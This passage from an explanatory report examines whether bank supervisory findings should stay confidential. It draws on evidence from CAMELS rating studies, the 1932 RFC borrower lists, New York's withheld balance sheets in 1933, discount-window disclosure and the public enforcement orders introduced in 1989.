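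Hirtle and Lopez reached a more favorable conclusion about old ratings. Using data from 1989 to 1995, they found that private information from the last examination remained useful for 6 to 12 quarters (summarized in Lopez 1999, *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*). This is compatible with Cole and Gunther's result, because Cole and Gunther tested whether an old rating was better than current public data, while Hirtle and Lopez tested whether it added anything to that data. Hirtle and Lopez also judged a bank's condition by its latest CAMEL rating, so some of the persistence they found could come from examiners who were slow to change their minds.

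By either estimate, a rating loses most of its informational value to investors within about three years, long before the 25-year secrecy period that the OCC and FDIC proposed in 2026 would end.

### Examiners as producers of information

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, looks at how examiners come to know more than the public. It covers 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Past ratings, public accounts and market data explained 70–80% of the variation in the ratings. The study then looks at when examiners' ratings differed from what those data predicted.

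Examiners' ratings departed further from the prediction when examiners could learn more in person. The average gap between rating and prediction was 0.027 grades larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones, a difference equal to about 12% of the overall average gap. This effect was concentrated among privately held banks, about which outsiders know least. Ratings from examiners based 50 miles or more from the bank were 0.033 grades closer to the prediction.

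These differences are small, but banks respond to the ratings. When examiners gave a rating one grade tougher than predicted, the bank's assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The average gap was a little under a quarter of a grade, so if banks respond in proportion, a rating tougher by that much would shrink assets by about 1.3%. This supports the last step of the candor argument, that banks act on bad reports the public never sees, but it does not show that they would act more slowly on published ones.

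Part of the gap reflects the examiner rather than the bank. Some examiners were consistently tougher than others, and average ratings swung from 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted during the global financial crisis to 0.08 grades tougher in 2014. In discussing the paper, Tomy (2026), an accounting scholar at the University of Chicago, asked how much of the difference comes from private information and how much from the examiner's discretion. Beyhaghi and colleagues answer that unexpected ratings still affected banks after accounting for each examiner's usual toughness.

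The on-site result is about as close as this research comes to measuring candor, since examiners who visit a bank can question its managers face to face. But a visit also gives them immediate access to detailed records, and the study cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the records.

### How much depends on goodwill

Examiners can demand a bank's loan contracts, payment histories and board minutes, and lying to a federal examiner is a crime. If supervision relied only on existing records that examiners knew to ask for, publishing their findings would do little to reduce the information they receive.

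Banks' goodwill matters more for information nobody has written down, such as a treasurer's suspicion that a large depositor is about to leave. It also helps examiners learn which of a bank's many files deserve their attention. *Transparency and Confidentiality* (2014), an article about the disclosure rules that followed the financial crisis, raises the specific concern that financial institutions will become reluctant to give the government data *voluntarily*. Examiners also can't demand memos that were never written, and managers may stop writing awkward ones if they expect outsiders to read them.

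A supervisor could also use the threat of publication to encourage cooperation. The banking lawyer Margaret Tahyar notes in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, published in Banking Perspectives, that the Comptroller of the Currency may disclose an examination if a national bank's response to it is unsatisfactory. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier calculation published only the problems that banks had tried to hide. Admitting a problem would still cost the bank $2 million, but hiding it would cost $4 million on average instead of $3 million, so the bank would have more reason to be honest than under full secrecy. This works only if the threat is credible, and a supervisor who feared that publication would cause a run might never carry it out.

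No study has directly measured how candid banks or examiners are with and without confidentiality. Lopez warned in 1999 that publishing ratings could damage the exchange of information between bankers and examiners, and called for more research. Twenty-five years later, Mehran and Spatt still found little research on the costs and benefits of publishing more. A good test would need two groups of similar banks, only one of which had its findings published, and a record of whether the banker or the examiner first raised each problem. Researchers have no such comparison group because US agencies keep almost all current ratings confidential. The nearest substitute is to compare behavior before and after 1989, when formal orders became public.

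It is plausible that confidentiality makes banks and examiners more candid, but the effect has not been measured. The argument is most convincing for worries that nobody has written down and for recent judgments about a bank's managers. It is least convincing for hard data that the bank must produce anyway.

### Secrecy and the accountability of supervisors

Critics also object that secrecy shields supervisors from scrutiny. Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, criticized this secrecy in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*. In Open Banker, three writers who usually disagree about policy wrote that supervisors "almost never have to show their work". The writers worry that this makes supervisors complacent and vulnerable to capture, in which they start to serve the industry they oversee.

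Much of the evidence that secret examinations are valuable comes from the agencies that conduct them, and outside researchers cannot check it against the original data. Four Federal Reserve employees wrote the 2026 study of examiners, and the 1998 study of bond prices drew on confidential OCC records. DeYoung and colleagues left four numbers out of their published rating model so that readers could not use it to reconstruct banks' ratings.

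Secrecy also does not seem to make examiners especially frank. Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that examiners sometimes delay a downgrade for several quarters, even when a bank is clearly in poor condition, because they fear that they are wrong or that the bank's managers will challenge them. These accounts come from private conversations, not a survey, but they describe timid behavior in a system that is supposed to prevent it. Publication might help, because outsiders would notice a late downgrade. It might also make examiners more hesitant, because a mistaken downgrade would harm the bank more if it were public.

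When he was vice chairman of the FDIC, Thomas Hoenig suggested a narrower form of disclosure. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he wanted regulators to consider making large banks disclose significant findings, such as weak control systems, alongside their managers' explanations. Investors would learn of the weaknesses without seeing the whole report, but managers would still have a reason to keep quiet about the worst problems.

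Supervisors would still be somewhat hard to judge even if they published everything. Tarullo argues that senior officials struggle to monitor their own examiners, and those officials can already read the confidential files. Agencies respond by standardizing examiners' work, which can discourage the independent judgment that makes supervision valuable. Publication could lead examiners to rely even more on standard procedures, because a checklist is easier to defend in public than a hunch about a bank's chief executive.

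Defenders of confidentiality accept that accountability matters. George (2020), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, acknowledged that better public information could help hold supervisors to account, but said the benefits had to be balanced against other considerations. Prescott and Slivinski suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. This can expose serious mistakes without revealing anything about banks that are still open. But it covers only the failures, so the public never learns how many banks the supervisors rescued, or how many sound ones they burdened needlessly. Releasing every bank's ratings after a few years would fill that gap, but managers who expected to still be in the same job by then might be more guarded with their examiners.

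## Naming bank borrowers in 1932 and withholding balance sheets in 1933

Researchers have no published examination findings to study, so they have studied other events that suddenly gave the public more, or less, information about particular banks. Two happened during the Great Depression. In 1932 an officer of Congress released the names of banks that had borrowed from a government rescue agency. In 1933 New York State stopped publishing its banks' balance sheets, while federally chartered banks in the same towns kept publishing theirs. Each change affected some banks but not other, similar ones, so researchers can compare the two groups.

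### The lists of August 1932

Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) in January 1932 to lend to banks that were running out of cash. Depositors had no federal insurance at the time, and only 39% of banks were eligible to borrow from the Federal Reserve. *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) reports that the RFC charged interest rates 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the Federal Reserve's and lent for up to three years. It also kept its borrowers secret, even using codes in messages to its own loan offices.

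A law of July 21, 1932 gave the RFC new powers but required it to send Congress a monthly report naming its new borrowers. President Hoover considered a veto but relented when the Senate majority leader promised that the names would stay confidential unless Congress approved their release. On August 22, with Congress out of session, South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first report anyway. Anbil and Vossmeyer say Trimble acted alone. Butkiewicz, an economist at the University of Delaware, writes that the Speaker of the House, John Nance Garner, ordered the release. A contemporary report in Time magazine attributes the decision to Trimble but adds that Garner had forced the reporting clause into the law.

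The first list covered only loans that the RFC authorized between July 21 and July 31. Banks on the list could be named in the *New York Times*, while those whose loans were authorized even a day too early stayed anonymous. The cutoff had no obvious connection with a bank's health, and Trimble released every name in the report, so the list was close to a random sample of recent borrowers.

Trimble released four more lists by January 26, 1933. Together, the lists named every bank with a loan authorized in the rest of 1932 and every bank with a loan of more than $100,000 from before July 21. The later lists make a less clean experiment because a bank that borrowed in October knew it would probably be named, so it was probably more desperate than one that had borrowed in July.

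The *New York Times* and the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle* published the first list, and coverage was widespread. The lists gave each loan's size and interest rate, so depositors could see how much help their local bank had needed.

### What happened to the named banks

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks named on the lists than from banks left off them. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites a 2015 draft of Anbil's work, which estimated that being named reduced a bank's ratio of deposits to assets by 5–7%.

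That ratio can understate the withdrawals. Suppose a bank has $1 million of assets and $700,000 of deposits, and its ratio of deposits to assets falls by 6%, from 70% to 65.8%. If the bank borrowed to replace the lost deposits, its assets stayed the same and depositors withdrew $42,000. If it sold assets to pay depositors, its assets shrank too, and the same fall in the ratio means depositors withdrew about $123,000, or more than a sixth of their money.

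*Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), an earlier version of the study, also found that the effect on the first banks named faded after later lists named others. This result deserves less weight because the published article's abstract omits it.

The named banks also reduced their lending. Anbil and Vossmeyer studied 325 banks in the Federal Reserve's Atlanta district that could borrow from either the RFC or the Federal Reserve's discount window, which stayed confidential. They compared changes after August 1932 with those at banks that used only the discount window. By this measure, loans at the 55 named banks fell by 15.3 percentage points and securities by 9.8. At banks that kept borrowing from the RFC, they fell by 5.5 and 5.2 points. These groups had similar balance sheets at the end of 1931, but the banks later chose where to borrow, so part of the gap could reflect troubles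 that their accounts did not yet show.

Publication also changed which banks asked for help. Vossmeyer counted applications to the RFC from banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. An average of 3.45 banks a day applied for the first time before the first list was published, compared with 0.60 a day between then and the start of federal deposit insurance. Total requests fell much less, from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because existing borrowers kept applying. The RFC did not become more likely to reject applicants, so a higher risk of rejection does not explain the drop in new applicants. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and some of the drop would have happened anyway if the neediest banks had applied in the RFC's first months.

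In the Atlanta district, 67 banks that had used the RFC before August 22 either moved to the discount window or stopped borrowing. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer 2019) found that only weaker banks, with fewer liquid assets, kept using the RFC, while the confidential discount window attracted stronger ones. An RFC loan was therefore a worse sign about a bank than when sound banks had borrowed there too. Economists call banks' reluctance to be seen borrowing "stigma". Banks in Prescott's model hide problems from examiners for a similar reason.

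### The dispute over whether the lists caused runs

Economists disagreed about the effects of publishing the lists long before anyone compared deposits at named and unnamed banks. According to Vossmeyer, Butkiewicz used monthly totals of RFC lending in a 1995 study and concluded that publication had undone the agency's early success, while Joseph Mason used records of individual Federal Reserve member banks in a 2001 study and found that publication had positive effects.

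Anbil's comparison favors Butkiewicz on the narrower question of whether depositors punished the banks they saw on the lists. It can't show that the lists caused the panic that shut the country's banks in March 1933, six months after the first list appeared. Butkiewicz's own history traces that panic to Detroit. The RFC was willing to rescue a bank there in February, but a senator insisted that Henry Ford, who had $7 million on deposit, agree to be repaid after everyone else, and Ford refused. The lists could still have made the panic worse by discouraging banks from borrowing in the months before it. Butkiewicz notes that in September and November 1932 banks repaid the RFC more than they borrowed from it.

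The withdrawals may have been rational. According to Butkiewicz, the RFC often took a bank's best loans as collateral. If the bank failed, the RFC had first claim on those loans and the depositors had to share what remained. Depositors who read in the newspaper that their bank had a large RFC loan therefore had reason to worry about their money.

### New York's missing balance sheets

American banks had long published summaries of their balance sheets, known as call reports, in local newspapers. The federal government closed every bank for four days from March 6, 1933, and said that only solvent ones would reopen. It also skipped that month's call reports. The OCC soon required national banks to publish again, but New York's regulator thought depositors were still "panic-stricken" and suspended reports from state-chartered banks until 1935.

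Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, used this difference to measure what withholding the reports did to deposits. They took balance sheets from a directory that bankers bought to check on other banks and that ordinary depositors rarely saw. They left out New York City, Albany and Buffalo, whose banks were larger and had different customers. That left 771 mostly small-town banks in June 1931, falling to 661 by June 1933. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, is simple in outline:

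effect of withholding = change in deposits at state banks − change in deposits at national banks

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both kinds of bank equally, such as the Depression. The method assumes that deposits at the two kinds of bank would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before 1933. Anderson and Copeland also adjusted for each bank's size, capital, cash and securities. They separated state banks that were Federal Reserve members from those that were not, because only members could use the discount window. As a check, they repeated the calculation for New Jersey, where state banks kept publishing their balance sheets.

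| Deposits at state banks compared with national banks | New York, 1933 | New York, 1934 | New Jersey, 1933 | New Jersey, 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | +4.4% | +1.3% | −0.1% | −5.1% |
| Non-members | +3.4% | +1.7% | −3.9% | −0.3% |

Only the two New York figures for 1933 are statistically significant. Deposits were falling at both kinds of bank, but more slowly at the state banks. This advantage was similar for Federal Reserve members and non-members, which suggests that access to the discount window does not explain it.

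The effect is modest and depends on the adjustments. In the paper's unadjusted averages, typical deposits fell between 1931–32 and 1933 by about 13.5% at national banks, 13.4% at state member banks and 11.8% at other state banks. The regression is a better guide because it tracks each bank over time, while the averages cover a changing set of banks, some of which closed. Still, the 4% gap among member banks does not appear in the unadjusted averages. The New Jersey check is reassuring but imprecise, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way for member banks in 1933.

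The subtraction can also exaggerate the benefit to the banking system. If a nervous customer moved $1,000 from a national bank to a state bank in the same town, the national bank's deposits fell by $1,000 and the state bank's rose by $1,000. The gap between them widened by $2,000, although no money had left the town's banks.

### Why insured depositors may react differently

Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, a year before New York ended its suspension. If secrecy had been protecting the state banks from worried depositors, it should have mattered less once insurance gave those depositors less to worry about. The gap did shrink in 1934, and Anderson and Copeland could not distinguish what remained from zero. For non-members, though, the remaining 1.7% narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the gap may not have closed completely. The abstract of the published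 article, *Information management in times of crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2023), still reports a smaller outflow from state banks in 1933.

The two episodes are good evidence that uninsured depositors in a crisis respond to what they learn about individual banks. The RFC lists revealed one bad sign about each bank they named, whereas New York withheld the routine balance sheets of strong and weak banks alike, just after the government had promised that every reopened bank was solvent. Without that promise, withholding the balance sheets might have frightened depositors instead.

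Most household depositors today are insured, so the results are more relevant to uninsured deposits, which Anderson and Copeland put at about 40% of the US total in mid-2019. But companies with millions of dollars in a bank can see its quarterly accounts and share price and get professional advice. They may already know much of what a small-town depositor in 1932 learned from the newspaper, or they may react much faster to new information.

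Deposit insurance does not seem to protect a bank's reputation completely. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, studied the order in which banks reopened after the 1933 holiday. Deposits grew faster at banks that reopened at once than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. Depositors took a late reopening as a sign of weakness, sometimes wrongly, and the stigma lasted for a decade, most of it after insurance had begun. The resulting movement of money between banks and towns did not measurably affect how quickly local economies recovered.

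### Naming discount-window borrowers two years later

The Federal Reserve kept its borrowers' names secret through the 2007–2009 financial crisis. In 2008 Bloomberg requested them under FOIA, and Fox News brought a similar case. The Federal Reserve refused, arguing that disclosure would endanger the borrowers and therefore its own loans to them. *Bloomberg News v Federal Reserve Bank* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, points out that the RFC and its borrowers had made the same argument in the 1930s.

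On March 19, 2010, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the news organizations. The Federal Reserve had relied on FOIA's exemption for confidential business information obtained from outsiders, not on Exemption 8. The court held that the names and loan amounts were a record of the agency's own lending, not information obtained from the banks. It also refused to let the agency withhold records merely because disclosure might make its lending programs less effective. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 2011, and the Federal Reserve released the records that month.

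By then Congress had written a compromise into the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Federal Reserve must publish each discount-window borrower's name, the loan amount, the interest rate and information about the collateral at the end of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter of the loan, a delay of 24 to 27 months. For emergency lending programs, it must publish the names one year after the program closes. Until those dates the information is exempt from FOIA, although the Federal Reserve's chair may release it sooner if that would serve the public and not undermine the lending.

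A loan disclosed after two years reveals little about whether the bank can pay its depositors now, but the public can still judge whom the central bank helped and on what terms. The delay's effect on banks' willingness to borrow is harder to establish, because banks avoided the discount window even when the Federal Reserve named no borrowers. *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (2015) estimated that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On a $100 million loan, that is $440,000 and $1.26 million a year.

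Banks have remained reluctant to borrow from the discount window under the new law. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found clear evidence of this reluctance between 2014 and 2024, especially among smaller banks. It appeared months before the bank failures of March 2023 and had not subsided a year after them. Hal Scott, who studies financial regulation, is less sure that stigma explains it. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he argues that banks may avoid the window because other lenders offer better terms, and asks whether their reluctance makes runs more likely. Since banks were reluctant both before and after 2010, reluctance alone cannot show whether delayed publication made the problem worse.

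## Public formal orders and confidential informal actions

A formal enforcement order shows depositors what supervisors think is wrong with a bank and what they want it to change, whereas a list of borrowers shows only that a bank needed money. US agencies have had the power to issue such orders since 1966, but kept them confidential until Congress required publication in 1989. Economists can therefore compare the results of confidential and public orders.

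### From a private warning to a public order

Suppose the example bank does nothing about its matter requiring attention (MRA), the finding that it has never worked out how falling rents would affect its office loans. Its supervisor can then respond in several ways, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What it involves | Can the agency enforce it directly? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
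| MRA | Examiners tell the bank in writing to correct a weakness | No | No |
| Board resolution | The bank's directors resolve to fix the problem | No | No |
| Commitment letter | The directors promise the agency specific corrections | No | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank and the agency both sign a list of corrections | No | No |
| Written or formal agreement | The bank signs a binding agreement | Yes, through penalties or a further order | Normally |
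| Cease-and-desist order | The bank must stop a practice and repair the damage. If it accepts the order without a hearing, the result is a consent order | Yes, in federal court | Normally |
| Prompt corrective action directive | The bank must protect or rebuild its capital | Yes, in federal court | Normally |
| Civil money penalty | The bank, or a person who works for it, pays a fine | Yes | Normally |

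A board resolution gives the bank the most control, because the directors can change or end it without the agency's approval. Supervisors use one when the problem is fairly minor and they trust the directors to act. A memorandum of understanding can contain the same requirements as a formal agreement, so a bank choosing between them cares mainly about legal force and publicity. If the bank violates the memorandum, the agency can replace it with a formal order.

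The law leaves this choice largely to the agencies. They take formal action when they cannot resolve a problem privately, mostly against banks with a CAMELS rating of 4 or 5, according to *Regulatory Supervision through Deterrence* (Gopalan, Hann and Mazur, 2020). *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999) cites a count of 2,398 formal actions that the FDIC took over safety and soundness between 1980 and 1995, 89% of them against banks with the two lowest ratings. A published order therefore reveals much of what the secrecy rules protect, because readers can guess that the bank has a 4 or a 5.

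An order usually lasts two to four years. The agency ends it with another public document once the bank has made the required changes and its ratings have improved (An, Bushman and colleagues, 2022). Their paper, *Social Externalities of Bank Enforcement Actions*, covers 1,350 banks that received a severe order between 1997 and 2013. The orders included 769 cease-and-desist orders, 537 formal agreements and consent orders, and 44 prompt corrective action orders. More than a quarter of the banks received at least two orders.

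The number of formal actions rises after crises, and by one count it peaked at 874 in 2010. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2023), a research organization, counted 213 actions by banking regulators in 2021 and 217 in 2022, though it may define them differently.

### How the orders became public

The FDIC first proposed publishing its orders in 1985, a year after the failure of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, cost it $1.1 billion. FDIC chairman William Isaac wanted depositors and investors to help discipline banks. Banks replied that publication would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea, and the proposal stalled.

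By 1989 hundreds of savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages, had failed at great public expense. Congress responded with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). Section 913 required the agencies to publish every final enforcement order and any later change or termination.

The act did not cover written agreements, so a bank could stay out of the public record by negotiating an agreement instead of an order. Congress closed this loophole in the Crime Control Act of 1990, which covered agreements signed after November 29 of that year. Jordan and colleagues note that some listed banks were already announcing their formal actions voluntarily, because their lawyers considered them material to investors. But managers had wide discretion to decide what was material, and some tried to avoid disclosure.

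The duty to publish is now in section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which Counsel Stack's *Termination of status as insured depository institution* reproduces. An agency may withhold a written agreement if it decides that publication would be against the public interest, and it may delay publishing a final order if publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety and soundness.

### How supervisors changed their behavior

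*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) is the main study of the 1989 change. It found that once the public could see orders, supervisors issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on information that outsiders could check. The orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate.

To make the comparison, Kleymenova and Tomy first had to find orders that the agencies had kept secret. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), an earlier version of their study, describes several failed requests under the Freedom of Information Act. They instead used the termination documents that FIRREA required agencies to publish. If the FDIC issued a secret order in 1987 and lifted it in 1991, the termination document gave the bank's name, the type of order and its original date. They identified 213 earlier orders this way. For a later version, they also collected some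 orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives.

The 2019 version covers 1985 to 1997 and leaves out the quarter in which the law changed. It includes 1,105 commercial banks that received a severe order and 920 similar banks that did not, matched by size and county. To estimate how likely a bank was to receive its first order in a given quarter, it uses a hazard model, which in simplified form is:

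chance of a first order = baseline chance × exp(a × capital + b × bad loans + … + d × publication)

The variable "Publication" is 1 after the law changed in 1989 and 0 before. Its estimated coefficient, d, was 1.61. Since exp(1.61) is about 5, a bank with the same accounts was about five times as likely to receive an order after the change.

That figure is probably too high because the method misses any secret order that ended before August 1989, and so undercounts orders from the earlier period. Kleymenova and Tomy reduced the undercount, but could not eliminate it, by going back only four years, since most orders last at least two.

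The finding that regulators shifted toward public information depends less on how many secret orders the researchers found. Before 1989, a bank at the 75th percentile for capital was 0.98 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th, so capital made almost no difference. Afterwards it was 0.55 times as likely. Bad loans also came to matter more. A bank at the 75th percentile for nonperforming assets was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th before 1989, and 1.81 times as likely afterwards. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports a smaller change in a later working paper, from 1.48 to 1.75.

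That working paper also found that the average order grew by 46% and took another 5.5 years of education to understand. The wording matters because the public learns only what the order contains. A supervisor who expects criticism has reason to act where the published accounts already justify it, and to use standard wording that has survived earlier challenges. Both habits make an order easier to defend, but they also make it reveal less of what only examiners know.

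### The savings and loan crisis as a rival explanation

The agencies began publishing orders during a banking crisis. More than 100 insured banks failed every year from 1985 to 1992, and supervisors would probably have become stricter even if their orders had stayed secret. FIRREA also increased the penalties they could impose.

Kleymenova and Tomy tested this explanation by replacing the years just after the law with 1994 to mid-1998, when the crisis had passed, and got similar results. They also controlled for how far each bank was from its regulator's field office and how lenient its state's supervisors were, and publication still made an order more likely. In the published article, they add checks for the crisis and for competition from savings institutions, and report that the findings held up.

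The most convincing test compares counties with high and low newspaper circulation. Both had the same new law and the same national crisis, but supervisors could expect more attention where more people read a local paper. Chicago Booth reports that after 1989, supervisors became 40% more likely to issue orders in high-circulation counties than in the earlier period, and acted 31% faster there. These counties could have differed in other ways that mattered during the crisis. Still, a general crackdown would not obviously have been stronger where more people read newspapers, so publicity itself probably changed what supervisors did.

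### Deposits and failures under public orders

An order can reduce a bank's deposits even if it is secret, because it may force the bank to shrink. To isolate the effect of publicity, Kleymenova and Tomy subtracted the change in deposits after a secret order from the change after a public one, the same method used in the study of New York's missing balance sheets. They measured each change from the three years before an order to the three years after it. They estimated that publicity reduced total deposits by 7.0%. The estimate fell to 4.8% when they matched orders that lasted about equally long, and to 3.2% when they matched banks by size and state. For a bank with $940 million of deposits, these estimates range from $30 million to $66 million.

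A second analysis compared banks under public orders with banks under no order. At the banks under orders, uninsured deposits fell by 24.9% and insured deposits by 15.0%. Insured depositors had little reason to withdraw their money, so part of the decline probably came from banks shrinking to comply with the orders.

Local newspapers covered only about 10% of the orders. Uninsured deposits fell much further at the banks they wrote about, but this test is weak because it could not control for permanent differences between banks, and newspapers may have covered the worst cases.

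The money does not seem to have left the banking system. In *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, a separate summary of their research, Kleymenova and Tomy report that most of it went to banks in the same or surrounding counties and that deposits returned in the years after the order ended.

Banks under public orders also repaired their balance sheets more than banks under secret ones. In the 2019 version, their nonperforming assets fell by 0.7 percentage points more as a share of total assets. Their capital ratios rose by 0.4 points more in a matched sample, but the extra gain in the full sample was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for differences between banks.

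Despite these improvements, banks under public orders were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks under secret orders and failed nearly nine months earlier, according to the working paper's estimates as reported by Chicago Booth. The published article's abstract still says that failure "accelerates" but gives no percentage, so the 36–45% figure should be treated as provisional.

Publicity could have caused some of these failures by driving deposits away. There are at least three other explanations:

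- **Different banks received orders.** The 2019 version found that supervisors became more likely to issue orders against failing banks after 1989. If they had previously spared some doomed banks, public orders would be followed by more failures even if publicity did no harm.
- **The sample of secret orders favors survivors.** A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would normally have left no termination document for the researchers to find. The orders from the National Archives help with this problem but cover only two years.
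- **Congress changed the rules for closing banks.** A 1991 law created prompt corrective action, which pushes supervisors to close a bank soon after its capital is nearly gone. This would have sped up failures in the later years whether or not orders were public.

Closing an insolvent bank nine months earlier could save public money. During the savings and loan crisis, insolvent lenders that stayed open often took bigger risks and left the deposit insurer with larger losses. Pushing a sound bank into failure would waste public money, and the estimates do not distinguish between the two cases.

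Enforcement can also affect the surrounding economy. *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) examines severe actions against banks that operated in a single local market. The banks lent less, and their counties temporarily had slower income growth, fewer businesses and higher unemployment. But the study does not separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the order itself, and a confidential order that forced the same cut in lending might have done similar damage.

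### Share prices and contagion

Jordan and colleagues examined how investors reacted to the first orders they could see. In their 1999 working paper, a revised version of which appeared in the Journal of Financial Intermediation in 2000, they started with formal actions between 1989 and 1994 against banks with at least $300 million of assets. They looked for the first news report of each action, which was usually the bank's own announcement because regulators waited until everyone had signed before announcing it. They then removed companies that had other major news on the same days and those whose shares were nearly worthless or rarely traded, which left 35 bank holding companies.

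The companies' shares had an average abnormal return of −5.0% over the three days around the announcement. After about a month, they were 8% behind the market. These losses are substantial, but investors clearly did not expect most of the banks to close at once.

Depositors did not run either. Total deposits fell by an average of 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement. Large time deposits, which often exceeded the insurance limit, fell by 10.3%, while small ones rose slightly. Kleymenova and Tomy found a stronger effect, but the results are compatible. Jordan and colleagues studied large companies for a single quarter without a comparison group, while Kleymenova and Tomy followed many more banks for three years.

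Investors reacted most when the order was a surprise. Shares of the four companies that had reported no quarterly losses in the year before the announcement had an average abnormal return of −8.4%, compared with −1.4% for the nine companies with three quarterly losses. Shareholders of those nine companies had already taken much of their loss before the order, because the news had reached investors earlier. Over the previous year, the nine companies' shares had lagged other banks in the region by 73 percentage points, compared with 24 points for the four companies without losses.

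The study's evidence on contagion is more striking. Announcements had no measurable effect on banks in other regions and little on most banks nearby. The exception was the first order in a troubled region. When Bank of Boston announced the first one in New England, the region's other bank shares had an average abnormal return of −2.6%:

| Other New England banks, by exposure to commercial property | Abnormal return over three days |
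|---|---|
| Most exposed third | −6.1% |
| Least exposed third | −0.2% |

Investors seem to have concluded that examiners had found serious trouble in commercial property, and marked down the banks that had lent most heavily against it. If they had panicked, they would have sold both groups. But the Bank of Boston result comes from one announcement, so other news about New England property in those three days could have distorted it.

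The study is good evidence that the agencies could publish orders during a banking crisis without setting off a general panic. It is weaker evidence about the most fragile banks, because it left out four companies whose shares had already fallen below $2. It also covers a period when most household depositors had insurance, unlike the depositors who read the lists of borrowers in 1932.

### Whether publicity encourages private deals

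Publishing formal orders gives banks and supervisors a reason to settle informally. A bank that fears losing deposits might accept a demanding memorandum of understanding to avoid a mild public order, and a supervisor might prefer a quick private promise to a long negotiation over a document that could frighten depositors. *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) makes the related argument that regulators who fear runs or damage to their own reputations will delay disclosing bad news, and that the eventual shock will be larger because investors have less time to help.

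Kleymenova and Tomy found that supervisors issued more formal orders after the law made them public in 1989. If supervisors had mainly wanted to avoid publicity, they should have issued fewer, especially where many people read newspapers. At least for formal action, they apparently worried more about looking lax than about alarming depositors.

This does not settle the question, because informal actions could have increased too. Suppose a supervisor took 10 formal and 30 informal actions in one year, then 20 formal and 80 informal actions after publication began. The formal share would have fallen from 25% to 20%, but the public record would show only the rise from 10 to 20 formal actions. Measuring the shift would require confidential data on how agencies treated banks with the same rating before and after 1989. The FDIC could probably assemble such data, since its count of formal actions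 back to 1980 already includes each bank's rating.

The loophole of 1989–90 allows a more limited test. For almost 16 months, cease-and-desist orders were public but written agreements were not. If banks and supervisors were avoiding publicity, agreements should have become more common during those months and less common after November 1990. The test would show whether publicity affected the choice between these two legally binding documents, though not how many banks escaped formal action.

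### The 2026 limits on examiners' criticism

In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC raised the standard for both confidential criticism and public orders. The first section described how their joint rule applies to MRAs. The rule also defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is one of the main legal grounds for a cease-and-desist order, some fines and ending a bank's deposit insurance. Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* notes that no regulation had defined the term before.

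Some courts had relied on a description that John Horne, a federal regulator of savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. It covered imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences included "abnormal risk or loss or damage to an institution". The new definition covers such conduct only if it has already materially harmed the bank, or is *likely* to materially harm the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

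The test for an MRA is slightly easier to meet, because examiners need only show that they could reasonably expect such harm. Some problems therefore justify a confidential finding but not a public order on these grounds. In the example bank, falling rents might justify an MRA about the office loans as soon as examiners could reasonably expect losses. A cease-and-desist order for an unsafe practice might have to wait until large losses were likely, perhaps when borrowers had begun to miss payments. By then the bank's published accounts would show much of the trouble, so investors would learn less from the order.

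Agencies can still issue orders on other grounds, including violations of law and breaches of fiduciary duty. The definition of an unsafe or unsound practice also applies to informal actions whenever the agencies use that label. The OCC and FDIC explain that they sometimes use such findings to build the record for a later formal order. If examiners record fewer of these findings in private, the agency may have less to rely on for a public order.

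The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal. One supporter argued that heavy use of MRAs had moved policy from public rulemaking into private supervision of one bank at a time. This is a drawback of secrecy, since a bank can object publicly to a proposed regulation but cannot publish a finding it disputes. A clearer standard gives banks a stronger basis for an appeal, but it does not help outsiders judge whether examiners applied the standard well.

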